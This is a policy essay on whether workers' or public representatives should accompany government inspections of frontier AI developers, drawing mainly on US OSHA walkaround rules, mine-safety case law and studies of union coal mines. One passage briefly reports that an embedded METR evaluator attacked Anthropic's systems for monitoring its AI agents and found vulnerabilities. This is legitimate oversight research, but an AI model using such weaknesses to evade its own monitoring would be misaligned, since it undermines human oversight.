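# Should independent representatives accompany government inspections of AI developers?

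## What it means to accompany an inspection

In some industries, a representative whom neither the agency nor the management chose joins the government inspector and the managers on a tour of the company. This person represents the workers or another group that bears the consequences of whatever the inspector misses. US mining law gives miners such a representative. In most other private US workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets one representative of the employer and one of the employees join the physical tour of the site, known as the walkaround. The question is whether governments should do something similar when they inspect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

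In an ordinary foundry inspection, the inspector shows her credentials, asks the plant manager about safety rules for visitors, and walks the floor with the manager and a furnace operator whom the other workers picked. The inspector alone decides where to look, what to photograph, whom to question and whether to issue a citation, which is a formal finding that the company broke a rule. The furnace operator can point things out, explain them, and vouch for the inspector to a nervous colleague. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the 1970 Act, reflected this limit in the wording of its rule on outside representatives (Federal Register, 2024). It changed "participation" in the draft to "accompaniment" after commenters objected that the first word suggested a hand in running the inspection.

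### Inspections, audits and evaluations

An inspection is when officials with legal power to require access examine a company's premises, records or systems. An audit is a structured check of a company against a standard, which a public body or a private firm may carry out with or without that power. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and may not require a visit to the developer.

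Writers on AI governance use "auditing" and "evaluation" broadly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all as auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to cover the organisation as well as the model, and proposes audits in which private firms with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims. Both usages are reasonable, but neither shows whether an official who can insist on entry is present, which matters most for accompaniment.

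An outsider can accompany an inspection only if an official has a right to enter, and at AI developers that right depends on laws only a few years old. Two recent arrangements show how accompaniment differs from other outside scrutiny. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was embedded at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. The employee attacked some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was much like an inspection,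 but METR was there because Anthropic agreed to it, and there was no official to accompany.

### Who the other person might be

The simplest choice of representative is a worker from the site, like the furnace operator. She knows the place better than any visitor, but she depends on the company for her wages.

Workers may instead choose someone from outside, often a safety specialist from a union's headquarters. After a flash fire in a dust collection system killed a mechanic, the United Steelworkers sent such a specialist to join the OSHA inspector. The local union officials had never been through an inspection, but the specialist had been through several and sat on a national fire-safety committee on combustible dust.

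An appointed expert differs from a representative, even if the same engineer could fill either role. The agency chooses the expert to help with a technical matter, and the expert represents nobody. If the inspector decides to stop looking, the expert has no constituency to report back to and no particular standing to object.

Finally, some people accompany inspections to represent the public or another government. Some arms control arrangements let a government send an observer along with international inspectors. For representatives of the public, the nearest working example is in health and social care. In England, the Care Quality Commission brings "experts by experience" on its inspections, people who have used care services or looked after someone who did. *User involvement in regulation* (Richardson, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes them as full members of the inspection team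 who talk to patients and carers during the visit. But two contractors recruit them for the Commission, so they are somewhere between representatives and appointed experts. *What methods are used to promote patient and family involvement in healthcare*, a comparison of four countries, found that such roles range from attending a planning meeting to being a co-investigator on site.

An accompanying representative is someone who attends an inspection on behalf of workers, the public or another affected group and belongs to neither the agency nor management. This definition includes the furnace operator and the union specialist but not the appointed expert.

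### How their presence could help

The most obvious benefit is the representative's knowledge of where to look for faults. Sometimes this knowledge comes from working at the site, and sometimes it comes from outside. After a bucket truck rolled downhill in Pennsylvania and a power-line worker died, a representative from the national utility workers' union told the inspector about changes in the industry's equipment and practice, including the use of an inclinometer, which measures slope. According to the union, the crew had been trained so poorly that they did not see the relevance, so a representative from the site would probably have missed it too.

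A trusted companion may also make staff more willing to talk. The best example in the comments OSHA printed in the Federal Register is from a lead recycling plant in Massachusetts, where several Central American workers had lead poisoning. The first inspector spoke no Spanish, could not talk to the workers, and failed to identify the contaminated areas. The workers went to MassCOSH, a local safety group, which sent a Spanish speaker along on a second inspection. The workers then led the inspector to the worst spots, which were hard to find. The same site is rarely inspected both with and without a representative, so this example is more informative than most. But it is a single account from the group that supplied the representative. A hired interpreter might have done as well, though OSHA argued that workers may not confide in an interpreter they have never met, or in one who works for a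 law enforcement agency.

A representative's presence may also change how the inspector behaves. An inspector who is tired, or on friendly terms with the manager, may skip the far end of the site if only the manager is watching, but may be less willing to do so in front of a workers' representative. The utility workers' union told OSHA that its representatives had made the difference between fair investigations and ones that favoured the employer. There is little evidence for this effect, partly because inspectors are unlikely to volunteer that it happens.

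Finally, a representative can help make sure that repairs are done. An inspector may order a guard rail and not come back for a long time. A representative who heard the order, and who works on the site or knows people who do, can check whether the rail was installed and call the agency if it wasn't. A specialist who flies home the same evening is much less able to do this.

### How it could hurt, or do nothing

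An accompanying representative takes up some of the inspector's attention, and an inspector who is settling an argument can't examine the machinery. In 1970 Senator Peter Dominick of Colorado warned that walkarounds could turn into collective bargaining sessions, and proposed that inspectors merely consult employees at a reasonable time. Congress rejected his amendment.

Representatives may also want something other than a good inspection. Employers told OSHA that unions would use the visit to recruit members and that lawyers would use it to find clients or gather evidence for lawsuits. OSHA replied that the inspector can send away anyone who interferes. That deals with open disruption, but it does less to stop a representative who behaves well while steering the inspector towards whatever helps a pay dispute. Sincere representatives can also be wrong. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital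 company, complained that an outsider brought in by a union gave OSHA scientifically unsound information, although OSHA did not use it.

An accompanying representative can make staff less candid rather than more. A worker who would tell an inspector about a supervisor's shortcut in private may keep quiet if a colleague is listening, and an engineer may say less in front of someone who might repeat it outside. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners ask for "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with a developer's staff, which isn't possible with a third person in the room. Management may also become less cooperative. One commenter said that most employers let OSHA in without a warrant, but that more of them would demand one if outsiders came along.

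A representative may also notice something real without it making any difference. *Involving Service Users in Care Regulation* (Kok, Palimetaki and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 empirical studies, one of which is close to this case. The Dutch care inspectorate trained lay people to join its inspectors in homes for older people, where they interviewed residents and wrote down what they saw. The inspectorate found this laborious and, by its own standards, learned little that was new. Those standards were part of the problem, because inspectors discounted notes about residents' daily lives on the grounds that they could not verify them. The training had also taught the lay people to look at the homes much as inspectors do. In other studies in the review, inspectors credited service users with noticing things they would otherwise have missed. The Dutch pilot is therefore decent evidence that a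 badly designed scheme wastes effort, but weaker evidence that outsiders have nothing to add.

### Why detection is hard to measure

It would be nice to settle this by counting the hazards that inspectors miss with and without a representative. Nobody can do it from the records, because a hazard that nobody found is not in them. What the records contain is citations, and the number of citations depends on two unknowns at once:

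citations = hazards present × share of hazards found

(This pretends that every hazard an inspector finds leads to one citation, which is generous.)

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, and an inspector working alone finds a fifth of them. The next year, the managers know a representative will come too, so they expect a harder visit and fix 40 hazards beforehand. The inspector and the representative together find half of the remaining 60. The table also shows an alternative second year, in which no representative comes and the managers let the plant run down.

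| | Hazards present | Share found | Citations | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, inspector alone | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Year 2, with a representative | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Year 2, inspector alone, plant neglected | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |

Citations rise by half in both versions of the second year, although the plant has become much safer in one and much more dangerous in the other. A researcher who has only the citations cannot tell which happened. Citations can also fall when detection improves. If the managers had fixed 70 hazards before the representative came, the inspector and representative would have found half of the remaining 30, and citations would have dropped to 15.

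Researchers therefore use other measures, which also have problems. A long visit may reflect a thorough search or a long argument about who may enter a room, and a representative who takes the inspector straight to the lead dust makes the visit shorter and better. Injuries are closer to what people care about, but workers with someone to back them may report injuries they used to hide, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. Serious accidents are also so rare at any one site that a change in their rate may take many years to show. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns kinds of disaster that have not happened yet, so there are no cases to count.

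Comparing accompanied inspections with unaccompanied ones is also difficult because representatives come where workers have organised or where something has already gone wrong. Several of the cases that unions described to OSHA, for example, were investigations of deaths. Such sites may have had a different number of hazards to begin with than other sites.

Direct evidence about accompaniment is scarce. None of the 13 studies that Kok and colleagues reviewed tested whether involving service users led to decisions that the users themselves would judge better. The gap extends beyond accompaniment. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should audit AI, but did not directly measure how well any of them worked.

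### Three answers

People who have argued about this in workplaces have mostly taken one of three positions. Which one looks right depends a lot on which of the effects above one thinks are large.

Some want representatives to have a plain right to attend. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, told OSHA that workers' confidence in their representative is reason enough to admit that person. It pointed out that employers choose their own representative for the walkaround without having to justify the choice. A plain right to attend makes most sense if accompaniment works mainly through trust and vigilance, since both suffer when someone else controls who comes.

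Others want no outsiders except experts the agency appoints. They argue that inspectors can already hire interpreters, take anonymous complaints and interview workers in private, and that a representative can reassure workers off the premises. This position is strong if outsiders mainly bring technical knowledge, because an appointed expert can supply it with fewer worries about loyalty. But this arrangement does nothing to check a lazy inspector, and it relies on workers trusting people the government picked.

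The remaining option is to let representatives attend under certain conditions, which OSHA chose in 2024. Under the text in the Federal Register, a representative from outside the company may attend if the inspector judges that there is good cause to think that person reasonably necessary to a thorough inspection, whether for technical knowledge, language skills or an ability to get workers to talk. This screens out many of the people employers worry about, but it also leaves the decision to the inspector, who is one of the people the representative might usefully watch. Texas RioGrande Legal Aid suggested limiting that discretion by presuming that the workers' choice is necessary unless the employer shows good cause to the contrary, but OSHA did not adopt the suggestion.

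## The right of miners' representatives to accompany mine inspectors

Miners in the United States have had a legal right to send a representative with federal inspectors since 1969. The right is now set out in section 103(f) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act). The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, without warning the company. MSHA schedules these programmed inspections itself instead of waiting for a complaint or an accident, so miners can use the right regularly even where nothing has gone wrong.

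### How section 103(f) works

The miners and the operator (the company that runs the mine) may each send a representative on the inspector's tour. MSHA's regulations define a miners' representative as any person or organisation that represents two or more miners at the mine. The miners don't have to hold a vote, and different groups can choose different representatives. The representative files a name, contact details and proof of the designation with the local MSHA office and sends a copy to the operator, who must post it on the mine's bulletin board.

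Congress granted the right "for the purpose of aiding such inspection". Senator Jacob Javits, who sponsored the Senate bill, argued in 1977 that a worker who knows the premises makes the inspection more thorough, and that miners who go along learn about safety. The representative may also attend the inspector's conferences at the mine before and after the tour. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), an independent body that hears disputes under the Act, described one representative's work in *Sherwin Alumina Company, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2015). At Sherwin's refinery in Texas, the miners' representative explained the plant's processes to inspectors, gave them the names of other miners to consult, attended the closing conferences and told colleagues the results.

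A representative who works for the operator loses no pay for time spent on the inspection, but the operator does not pay representatives from outside its workforce. Senator Jesse Helms tried and failed to remove the pay requirement. The inspector may admit extra representatives, in equal numbers for each side, if they would help, but the operator normally has to pay only one. FMSHRC (1992) made an exception for a Peabody mine where the inspection split into separate parties covering different areas.

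If the miners have no representative, the inspector must instead consult "a reasonable number of miners" about health and safety. Under MSHA's 1978 guidance, the inspection takes precedence, and an inspector who faces long delays or competing claims to be the representative may proceed without one.

An operator who turns away a properly chosen representative breaks the law and can receive a citation immediately. In the mid-1990s the maximum penalty was $50,000, plus up to $5,000 for each day the operator failed to correct the violation. The inspector can also issue a withdrawal order, which can close part of the mine. Actual fines could be much smaller than the maximum. At Benjamin Coal in Pennsylvania, where the miners had voted 261 to 209 against joining the United Mine Workers of America, the company ordered two of the union's safety representatives off the site during an inspection. *FMSHRC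 ALJ decision Docket PENN 86-125-D* (Koutras, 1987) ordered the company to stop blocking them and to pay $100. For a working mine, the threat of a withdrawal order is probably a better deterrent than a fine.

If an inspector wrongly prevents someone from coming along, the citations from that inspection can still stand. In December 2005 an inspector visited a three-person limestone quarry in Tennessee and found that its owner, Pat Stone, lacked the training that new miners need. The inspector escorted Stone off the property, refused his request to come along, and wrote 11 citations after touring the quarry alone. A judge threw out the citations and the order removing Stone, to deter MSHA from doing this again. In FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. SCP Investments, LLC* (2009), three of the four commissioners agreed that the inspector had violated Stone's right, but all four held that the judge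 could not void the citations for that reason. Under section 103(f), compliance with that section is not "a jurisdictional prerequisite" to enforcing the Act. The Senate committee that drafted it had also explained that a missing representative should not undo the results of an inspection.

The commissioners disagreed about what Stone should get instead. Two wanted the judge to exclude evidence from the inspection if Stone's absence had damaged his defence. The chairman preferred to let the judge consider Stone's absence when weighing the evidence, and the fourth commissioner thought the absence should make no difference. Their reading of the last sentence covers the miners' right as well as the operator's, but none of these remedies would help miners much. Excluding evidence helps a company fight a citation, whereas miners whose representative was kept out of an inspection usually want the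 citation to stand. Section 103(f) therefore protects representatives much better from the operator than from the inspector, which matters if part of their job is to check on the inspector.

### Outsiders and the liability waiver

Operators have fought hardest over representatives who don't work at the mine. The leading case began on 15 April 1986 at Deer Creek, an underground coal mine in Utah run by Emery Mining. Thomas Rabbitt, a safety official from the Mine Workers' headquarters, asked the MSHA inspector if he could join a quarterly inspection alongside Mark Larsen, a Deer Creek miner. The inspector agreed, but the mine manager refused because Rabbitt was not an employee. The inspector began writing a citation, and after a phone call the manager gave in. The manager then demanded that Rabbitt sign a form releasing Emery from liability if he got hurt, and Rabbitt refused. The inspector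 added a second violation, the manager gave in again, and the group went underground.

Emery's main objection was that outsiders could come only if the operator consented or a union contract allowed it. FMSHRC unanimously rejected this in 1988, and the Tenth Circuit upheld that part of its decision in *Utah Power & Light Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1990). (Utah Power & Light owned the mine and had taken over the case.) Congress had promised pay to a miners' representative "who is also an employee of the operator", and the judges relied mostly on the word "also", which would be odd if every representative had to be an employee. They also thought outsiders could be useful. Rabbitt had held almost every job in a coal mine and had investigated fires and explosions elsewhere. Someone who has seen other mines may spot problems that the locals miss, and an operator has less power to pressure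 someone it doesn't employ.

Rabbitt pointed out a condition underground that led to a citation for violating the mine's roof control plan. This is about the most direct evidence in the court cases, but it isn't very strong, because nobody can know whether Larsen or the inspector would have noticed the condition soon afterward.

The commissioners split three to two over the waiver. For the majority, Backley and Lastowka (1988) reasoned in *Emery Mining v. MSHA & UMWA* that the operator had a legitimate interest to protect. Emery had lost much of its liability insurance after a 1984 disaster at its nearby Wilberg mine killed 27 miners, and it now asked all visitors except government inspectors to sign. Rabbitt had signed a similar release on earlier visits, and the union's own lawyer was unsure that waivers would keep representatives out. The majority compared the waiver to a promise not to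 reveal trade secrets, which a union's industrial hygienist in another case had to sign before entering a plant. They also noted that Larsen would have represented the miners that day even if Rabbitt had stayed away.

Commissioners Doyle and Nelson dissented. They argued that Congress had made the right subject only to regulations from the Secretary of Labor, so an operator could not add its own conditions. They thought that having to sign a waiver would discourage both the representative and the miners who might otherwise ask for help. The majority replied that the record held no convincing evidence of this, but the hearing concerned a man who did enter the mine, so it was unlikely to produce evidence of people being discouraged. The waiver question did not reach the Tenth Circuit, so FMSHRC's decision on it stood.

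Emery won in the end because nobody had listed Rabbitt on the form filed with MSHA. FMSHRC had excused this because the manager knew who he was, but the Tenth Circuit disagreed and cancelled the citations. Since a representative needs the backing of only two miners, the judges thought an operator must have a reliable way to check a stranger's authority. Otherwise an operator that turned someone away would risk penalties, and perhaps a partial closure, before anyone ruled on whether it had been right to refuse. The judges contrasted this with an operator that refuses entry to the inspector, where the government has to go to court and the operator can put its side before the inspection takes place.

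### Union organisers at non-union mines

Deer Creek was a unionised mine. In July 1990, a few months after the Tenth Circuit's ruling, seven miners at Kerr-McGee's non-union Jacobs Ranch surface mine in Wyoming named the Mine Workers and two of the union's employees as their representatives. One of the two had moved to Wyoming to unionise the area's coal mines. Kerr-McGee refused to post the form. It argued that only a union elected by a majority of workers could fill the role, and that the Mine Workers would use safety to recruit. It also claimed a property right to keep organisers off its land and away from its records.

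Rogers (1994), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Kerr-McGee Coal Corporation v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*, rejected all of these arguments. The Act did not mention elections, and Congress had already weighed property against safety when it granted a limited right of access. On recruitment, the court was concerned with how representatives behaved, not why they wanted the job. A union would lose its role if it used its access to sign up members in working areas, hand out leaflets or take confidential records, but it would do nothing wrong by winning miners' goodwill through useful safety work.

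*Thunder Basin* was nearly the same case. Eight workers at the non-union Black Thunder mine, also in Wyoming, had named two Mine Workers organisers as their representatives, and the organisers hoped the role would help them unionise the mine. The company argued that any purpose besides aiding the inspection was automatically an abuse. Kane (1995), in *Thunder Basin Coal Company v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*, held for the Tenth Circuit that an operator cannot bar someone in advance because of mixed motives, and must deal with actual abuses as they arise. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view at an earlier stage of the dispute, calling the abuse "entirely hypothetical" on the record before it and noting that representatives cannot roam the mine doing whatever they like.

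The company reasonably argued that much more was at stake than a walk with the inspector. Miners' representatives can also demand an immediate inspection when they have reason to suspect a violation or an imminent danger, obtain mine plans and some exposure records, and challenge the time an operator gets to fix a violation. Kane replied that FMSHRC had taken these powers into account. Abuse has also occurred. In a 1984 case involving Nacco Mining, the union admitted that it had chosen walkaround representatives for reasons unrelated to safety.

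The remedy for abuse is also awkward. Rogers suggested that an operator could refuse to post the form and deny access, and the Secretary of Labor would then decide whether the union had forfeited its role. But an operator who misjudges this gets a citation. Kerr-McGee also asked what would happen if two miners named a competitor or a customer as their representative. Rogers conceded that this worry had "intuitive appeal" but did not resolve it.

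Judge David Sentelle agreed with the result but doubted that the arrangement was constitutional, a question the parties had not raised. He wrote that requiring a mine to admit inspectors was different from requiring it to admit anyone two of its employees invited. He suggested that the lawyers in the case would not like having to open their file rooms to guests of any two secretaries. Academic lawyers were also debating the arrangement. *Walkaround Rights Under MSHA* (1994) disputes the view of two writers, Collyer and Klise, that workers at non-union mines should be able to name only a fellow employee.

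Jacobs Ranch had never had a miners' representative before the union arrived. By the time FMSHRC decided the case in 1993, about 92 of the mine's own workers had been named as representatives. The union had at least prompted miners to use a right they had not used before, although it is unclear from the number alone whether they wanted to improve inspections or to keep the Mine Workers out.

### Strikes and lockouts

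Miners can lose the right when they stop work. In May 1991 the miners at Cyprus Empire's Eagle No. 5 mine went on strike, and managers kept the mine on standby. An inspector arrived with Dean Carey, a striker who had been a walkaround representative there for nine years. The company refused to let Carey in because the people he represented were not working. The managers inside had chosen one of the company's safety inspectors as their own "miners' representative".

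FMSHRC's *Cyprus Empire v. MSHA and UMWA* (1993) sided with the company. The Act defines a miner as "any individual working in a coal or other mine", and strikers are not working in one. The commissioners added that strikers are not exposed to the mine's dangers while they are out, and can choose a representative again when they return. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it meant that a company employee chosen by managers spoke for the miners. Strikers may also return to hazards that were there during the strike, such as a bad roof.

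A lockout, in which the company keeps its workers out, has had a different result. Sherwin Alumina locked out about 450 workers in October 2014 and then refused to admit their representative, Joe Guzman. Judge Thomas McCarthy ruled for the workers, reasoning that they were still Sherwin's miners because the company had shut them out and could not permanently replace them. Sherwin had reported suspected sabotage, including a disabled overflow alarm and, two days into the lockout, water in the hydraulic systems of about 18 presses. It never found out who was responsible, and there was no evidence that Guzman had ever sabotaged anything. An operator can therefore reasonably fear sabotage by its workers without having much reason to exclude a particular representative.

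A long strike at Warrior Met Coal in Alabama nearly led to another ruling on whether strikers count as miners. From October 2022 the company repeatedly turned away the strikers' chosen representatives, and MSHA issued citations. The government withdrew the citations after the union offered to return to work, and McCarthy, in *Warrior Met Coal Mining LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, dismissed the cases in April 2023 without deciding the question. Warrior Met had meanwhile asked a state court to hold the union and some picketers in contempt, partly because they had tried to join inspections. The government argued that this request would scare miners away from using their rights. McCarthy (2023), in *Secretary of Labor v. Warrior Met Coal Mining LLC*, refused to rule for the government without a hearing because it was unclear whether the strikers had a right to join inspections.

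### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a non-union coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy. Any two of its miners could have named a representative, as the seven at Jacobs Ranch had. It is unclear whether any of them accompanied inspectors before the explosion, but they had reason not to volunteer. MSHA reported in December 2011 that managers had told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk, and that nobody at the mine had made a whistleblower disclosure in the four years before the explosion, despite the mine's long record of violations.

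Unionised miners can be wary too. Rabbitt testified that employees were "quite often" reluctant to let management know they had asked for someone from union headquarters. At Deer Creek, the chairman of the local safety committee had asked Rabbitt to come but, by the manager's account, denied it. Anonymity may help a little, and in the Warrior Met litigation McCarthy ruled that MSHA did not have to give the company the names of the miners who had chosen the representatives. But a miner who walks beside the inspector can't be anonymous, so at a mine like Upper Big Branch, miners may be able to use the right only through an outsider. After the explosion there, some of the miners named the Mine Workers as their representative for the investigation.

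Massey also routinely warned its crews of inspections, which is illegal. The head of security had trained the guards at the gate to announce an inspector's arrival over the radio. Dispatchers then told crews underground, who could hide or correct hazards before the inspector reached them. The dispatchers told investigators that they would have faced consequences for not passing on the warnings. In 2011 a jury convicted the head of security of lying to investigators about the practice and of trying to destroy documents.

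A representative who joins the inspector at the gate cannot stop someone from radioing a warning to the crew at the same moment. Unlike an outsider, a miner from the affected crew could tell the inspector what the section had looked like an hour earlier, but the miner would have to say it in front of a manager.

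## What the coal mine data show about detection

At Deer Creek, Thomas Rabbitt pointed out a roof problem that led to a citation, but one incident can't show whether representatives usually help inspectors find hazards. That would take a comparison of many inspections with and without representatives. Researchers have come closest in US mines by comparing union mines with non-union ones, since a union makes it more likely that someone will use the right to accompany the inspector.

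*Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?* (Morantz 2011) is the most thorough comparison of how MSHA inspects union and non-union mines. Alison Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, matched MSHA's records for underground bituminous coal mines from 1995 to 2009 with Department of Energy data on which mines had a union. Her data cover 269 union mines and 1,954 non-union ones, with 123 mines counted in both groups because they changed status. She compared them quarter by quarter, which matches MSHA's schedule of four inspections a year.

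Union mines were much larger, averaging 184 employees compared with 54 at nonunion mines, and large mines take longer to inspect. Morantz therefore used regressions to estimate the difference a union makes among mines with similar recorded characteristics, such as size, age, productivity, recent injuries and penalties, and MSHA district. She ran each regression six ways, using each of three measures of size with and without confidential data on geology and ownership.

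### More hours, but no more citations

Depending on the version, having a union predicted between 18 and 28 more hours of regular inspection a quarter. These figures are easy to misread, because Morantz also let the effect of a union vary with the size of the mine. The 18 to 28 hours are the difference at an imaginary mine with no workers, and the difference shrinks as the mine grows. In her baseline version, which measures size in full-time equivalents (one for every 500 hours worked in a quarter), the calculation is:

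extra hours = 24.1 − 21.0 × (full-time equivalents ÷ 100)

| Full-time equivalents at the mine | Extra inspection hours a quarter if it has a union |
|---|---|
| 25 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 115 | about 0 |
| 205 | −18.9 |

Morantz concluded that the extra inspection was mostly at smaller mines, where the difference of 13.6 hours is substantial, nearly two working days of an inspector's time. The formula goes further. The last row is about the size of the average union mine, so it implies that a typical union mine got less inspection than a non-union mine of the same size. The formula is probably unreliable on this point, because it fits a straight line through mines of very different sizes, and few union mines were close to the average. They formed two clusters, one of small mines and one of large mines.

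The length of each inspection followed almost the same pattern. Inspectors also spent about two percentage points more of their hours on site at union mines, and this difference varied little with mine size.

Morantz found no clear increase in citations to match the increase in hours. The baseline estimate, again before the adjustment for size, was 1.3 more citations a quarter at union mines, with a standard error of 1.5. The data do not rule out a difference, since they are compatible with anything from about 1.6 fewer citations to about 4 more. The upper figure is about the increase the same model predicts from adding 50 full-time workers to a mine.

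Inspectors at union mines wrote fewer citations per hour on site. The gap was between 18 and 31 citations per 1,000 hours before the size adjustment, and it was statistically significant in five of the six versions. As Morantz notes, this is expected when hours go up and citations don't, so it is not a separate finding.

Morantz found that union mines did not have significantly more violations involving high negligence or violations that MSHA classes as "significant and substantial", meaning reasonably likely to lead to a reasonably serious injury. These results don't show that representatives led inspectors to worse hazards, which could happen without raising the total number of violations.

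Union mines paid higher fines, by about a quarter in the baseline version before the size adjustment. MSHA sets most fines by adding up penalty points, and union mines received about 2.1 more points per violation for the ten most common kinds of significant and substantial violation. About 1.3 of those points were for the size of the mine, because MSHA's formula sorts mines into uneven size bands in a way that counts against union mines. Another 0.2 were for the number of people a hazard could affect, perhaps because miners at union mines work closer together. The remaining 0.7 or so might reflect more serious hazards or a stricter inspector.

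### What the extra hours could mean

The extra inspection hours at union mines may have improved detection even though the number of citations did not change. Suppose a small non-union mine has 50 violations and the inspector finds 40% of them. A similar union mine has only 40 violations, because the miners there complain until things are fixed, and the inspector spends longer and finds 50%. Both mines get 20 citations, although the union mine is safer and its inspector found a larger share of the violations.

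The extra hours may instead have been the least productive. Inspectors probably notice hazards like a missing machine guard or piles of coal dust early on, and after two days underground there may be little left that they know how to find. A representative could then lengthen the search without improving it much. The last few hours might still turn up something very important, but there is no sign of this in Morantz's results for serious violations.

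The extra time may also have gone into something other than searching. An accompanied inspector may spend longer explaining things, waiting for people, or listening to the representative and the manager disagree. The larger share of time on site rules out extra paperwork at the office, but it doesn't rule out these delays, which can happen underground.

These data don't show which of the three explanations is correct. They are good evidence that MSHA inspectors spent more time inspecting small union mines than small non-union ones, but they don't show whether the inspectors found a larger share of the problems in the union mines.

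### Nobody recorded who was present

The link to accompaniment is even weaker, because Morantz knew whether a mine had a union but not whether a representative accompanied the inspector. Miners at non-union mines also have the right to send a representative under section 103(f), and a union mine may have nobody available on the day of an inspection. If representatives joined many inspections at non-union mines, comparing union and non-union mines would understate their effect.

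It could also overstate it, because unions do many other things that might lengthen an inspection. The Mine Workers' local safety committees carried out their own inspections, followed MSHA's appeals and trained miners. The union's main contract also let them close dangerous sections of a mine. An inspector who knows that a committee will check the work afterwards may be more careful even when walking alone with the manager.

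MSHA's *Miners Representative Guide* tells miners that their knowledge of the site can give inspectors "a great deal of useful information". Morantz also raises the possibility that a miner on the tour can point out subtle hazards the inspector would otherwise miss, but she presents it as a hypothesis. She asks whether the extra enforcement came from experienced miners accompanying inspectors, from more complaints, or from something else, and leaves the question to future research. Complaints are probably not the direct cause of the extra regular inspection hours, since MSHA counts inspections that follow a complaint separately.

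The only earlier study of the same question came a little closer. David Weil's 1987 Harvard doctoral thesis compared union and non-union coal mines, mostly using 1982 data. According to Morantz, Weil found that union mines were more likely to have named a representative and had longer, more frequent inspections. They also received more citations per inspection, paid higher fines per violation and were less successful at getting fines reduced on appeal. They had less time to fix violations and got fewer extensions. Most of these differences were largest at small mines, as in Morantz's later data.

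The only sign that inspectors issued more citations per inspection at union mines comes from the early 1980s. The difference could mean that representatives helped inspectors find hazards, or that union mines had more hazards. Also, a representative named on a form did not necessarily turn up. Morantz could not reproduce the result for 1995 to 2009, when citations per inspection and the time allowed for repairs were about the same at union and nonunion mines. She had no data to check whether union mines still named more representatives.

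### Injuries and deaths

If union mines have fewer hazards, fewer miners should get hurt in them. Morantz (2013) tested this in *Coal Mine Safety* with similar data for 1993 to 2010. For the same number of hours worked, having a union predicted about 24% fewer traumatic injuries (95% confidence interval 14 to 32%) and about 65% fewer deaths (29 to 83%). The interval for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. Over the 18 years, 353 miners died in the mines she studied, 75 of them at union mines.

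With a physician's help, Morantz defined "traumatic" injuries as those that are hard to hide or dispute, such as amputations, fractures, burns and crushings. Other injuries showed the opposite pattern and were about 35% more common at union mines. Non-union miners probably keep quiet about injuries they can work through, or union miners report ones that others wouldn't, since it would be odd if unions prevented broken bones while causing repetitive strain. In the baseline version of the analysis, injuries of all kinds combined were about 15% more common at union mines, so a researcher who used the total would have wrongly concluded that those mines were more dangerous.

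This may partly explain why older studies found no benefit from unions. Two studies of the mid-1970s found more disabling injuries at union mines. The National Research Council, using data from 1978 to 1980, found that this difference disappeared with a measure less open to reporting bias. Union mines also had fewer deaths, but not after the council accounted for mine size. Appleton and Baker (1984) studied 213 mines in eastern Kentucky and western Virginia and found more injuries, including relatively serious ones, at the union mines. Critics objected to the study's data and methods, and it used only one year of data, from a decade full of strikes.

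Morantz doesn't think poor methods explain everything. When she applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to her own data, she got results similar to her main ones, so the mines may have changed. In her data, the gap in traumatic injuries was only about 8% from 1993 to 1998, too small to distinguish from chance, and more than 30% after that. She thinks the most likely reason is that the Mine Workers began training local safety committees seriously in the 1980s, and that it took years to develop enough skilled people. The evidence is thin and comes partly from union officials. If her explanation is correct, miners had a legal right to accompany inspectors for decades before many of them could use it well.

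Unions may have organised mines that were already safer, rather than making them safer. Most researchers who have considered this expect the opposite bias, with unions more common in dangerous mines because miners there have more reason to want one. But companies that neglect safety may be good at keeping unions out, and Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine. Survey data suggest that union miners were somewhat older.

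One way around this is to compare the same mine before and after it gains or loses a union, which takes permanent features like bad geology out of the comparison. Morantz did this for the 164 mines that switched. Deaths were still about 62% lower with a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries fell to about 10% in the baseline version, which was not statistically significant, and disappeared when she included the confidential data. She gives these results little weight because more than half of the switching mines had been through some upheaval around the same time, such as a new operator or a collapse in production. Her objection is fair, but the weaker result is still a reason to doubt that unions account for the whole 14 to 32%. Researchers studying OSHA inspections have taken another approach, comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with ones where it narrowly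 lost.

### Do fewer injuries explain the missing citations?

Union mines had the clearest safety advantage among large mines, but their extra inspection hours were mostly at small ones. Among the largest quarter of mines, the union ones had about 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 69% fewer deaths. Among the smaller half, there was no clear difference in traumatic injuries. This mismatch complicates the idea that union mines got no more citations because they had fewer hazards, which the injury results otherwise seem to support. Morantz also concludes from it that tougher enforcement probably doesn't explain much of the safety benefit.

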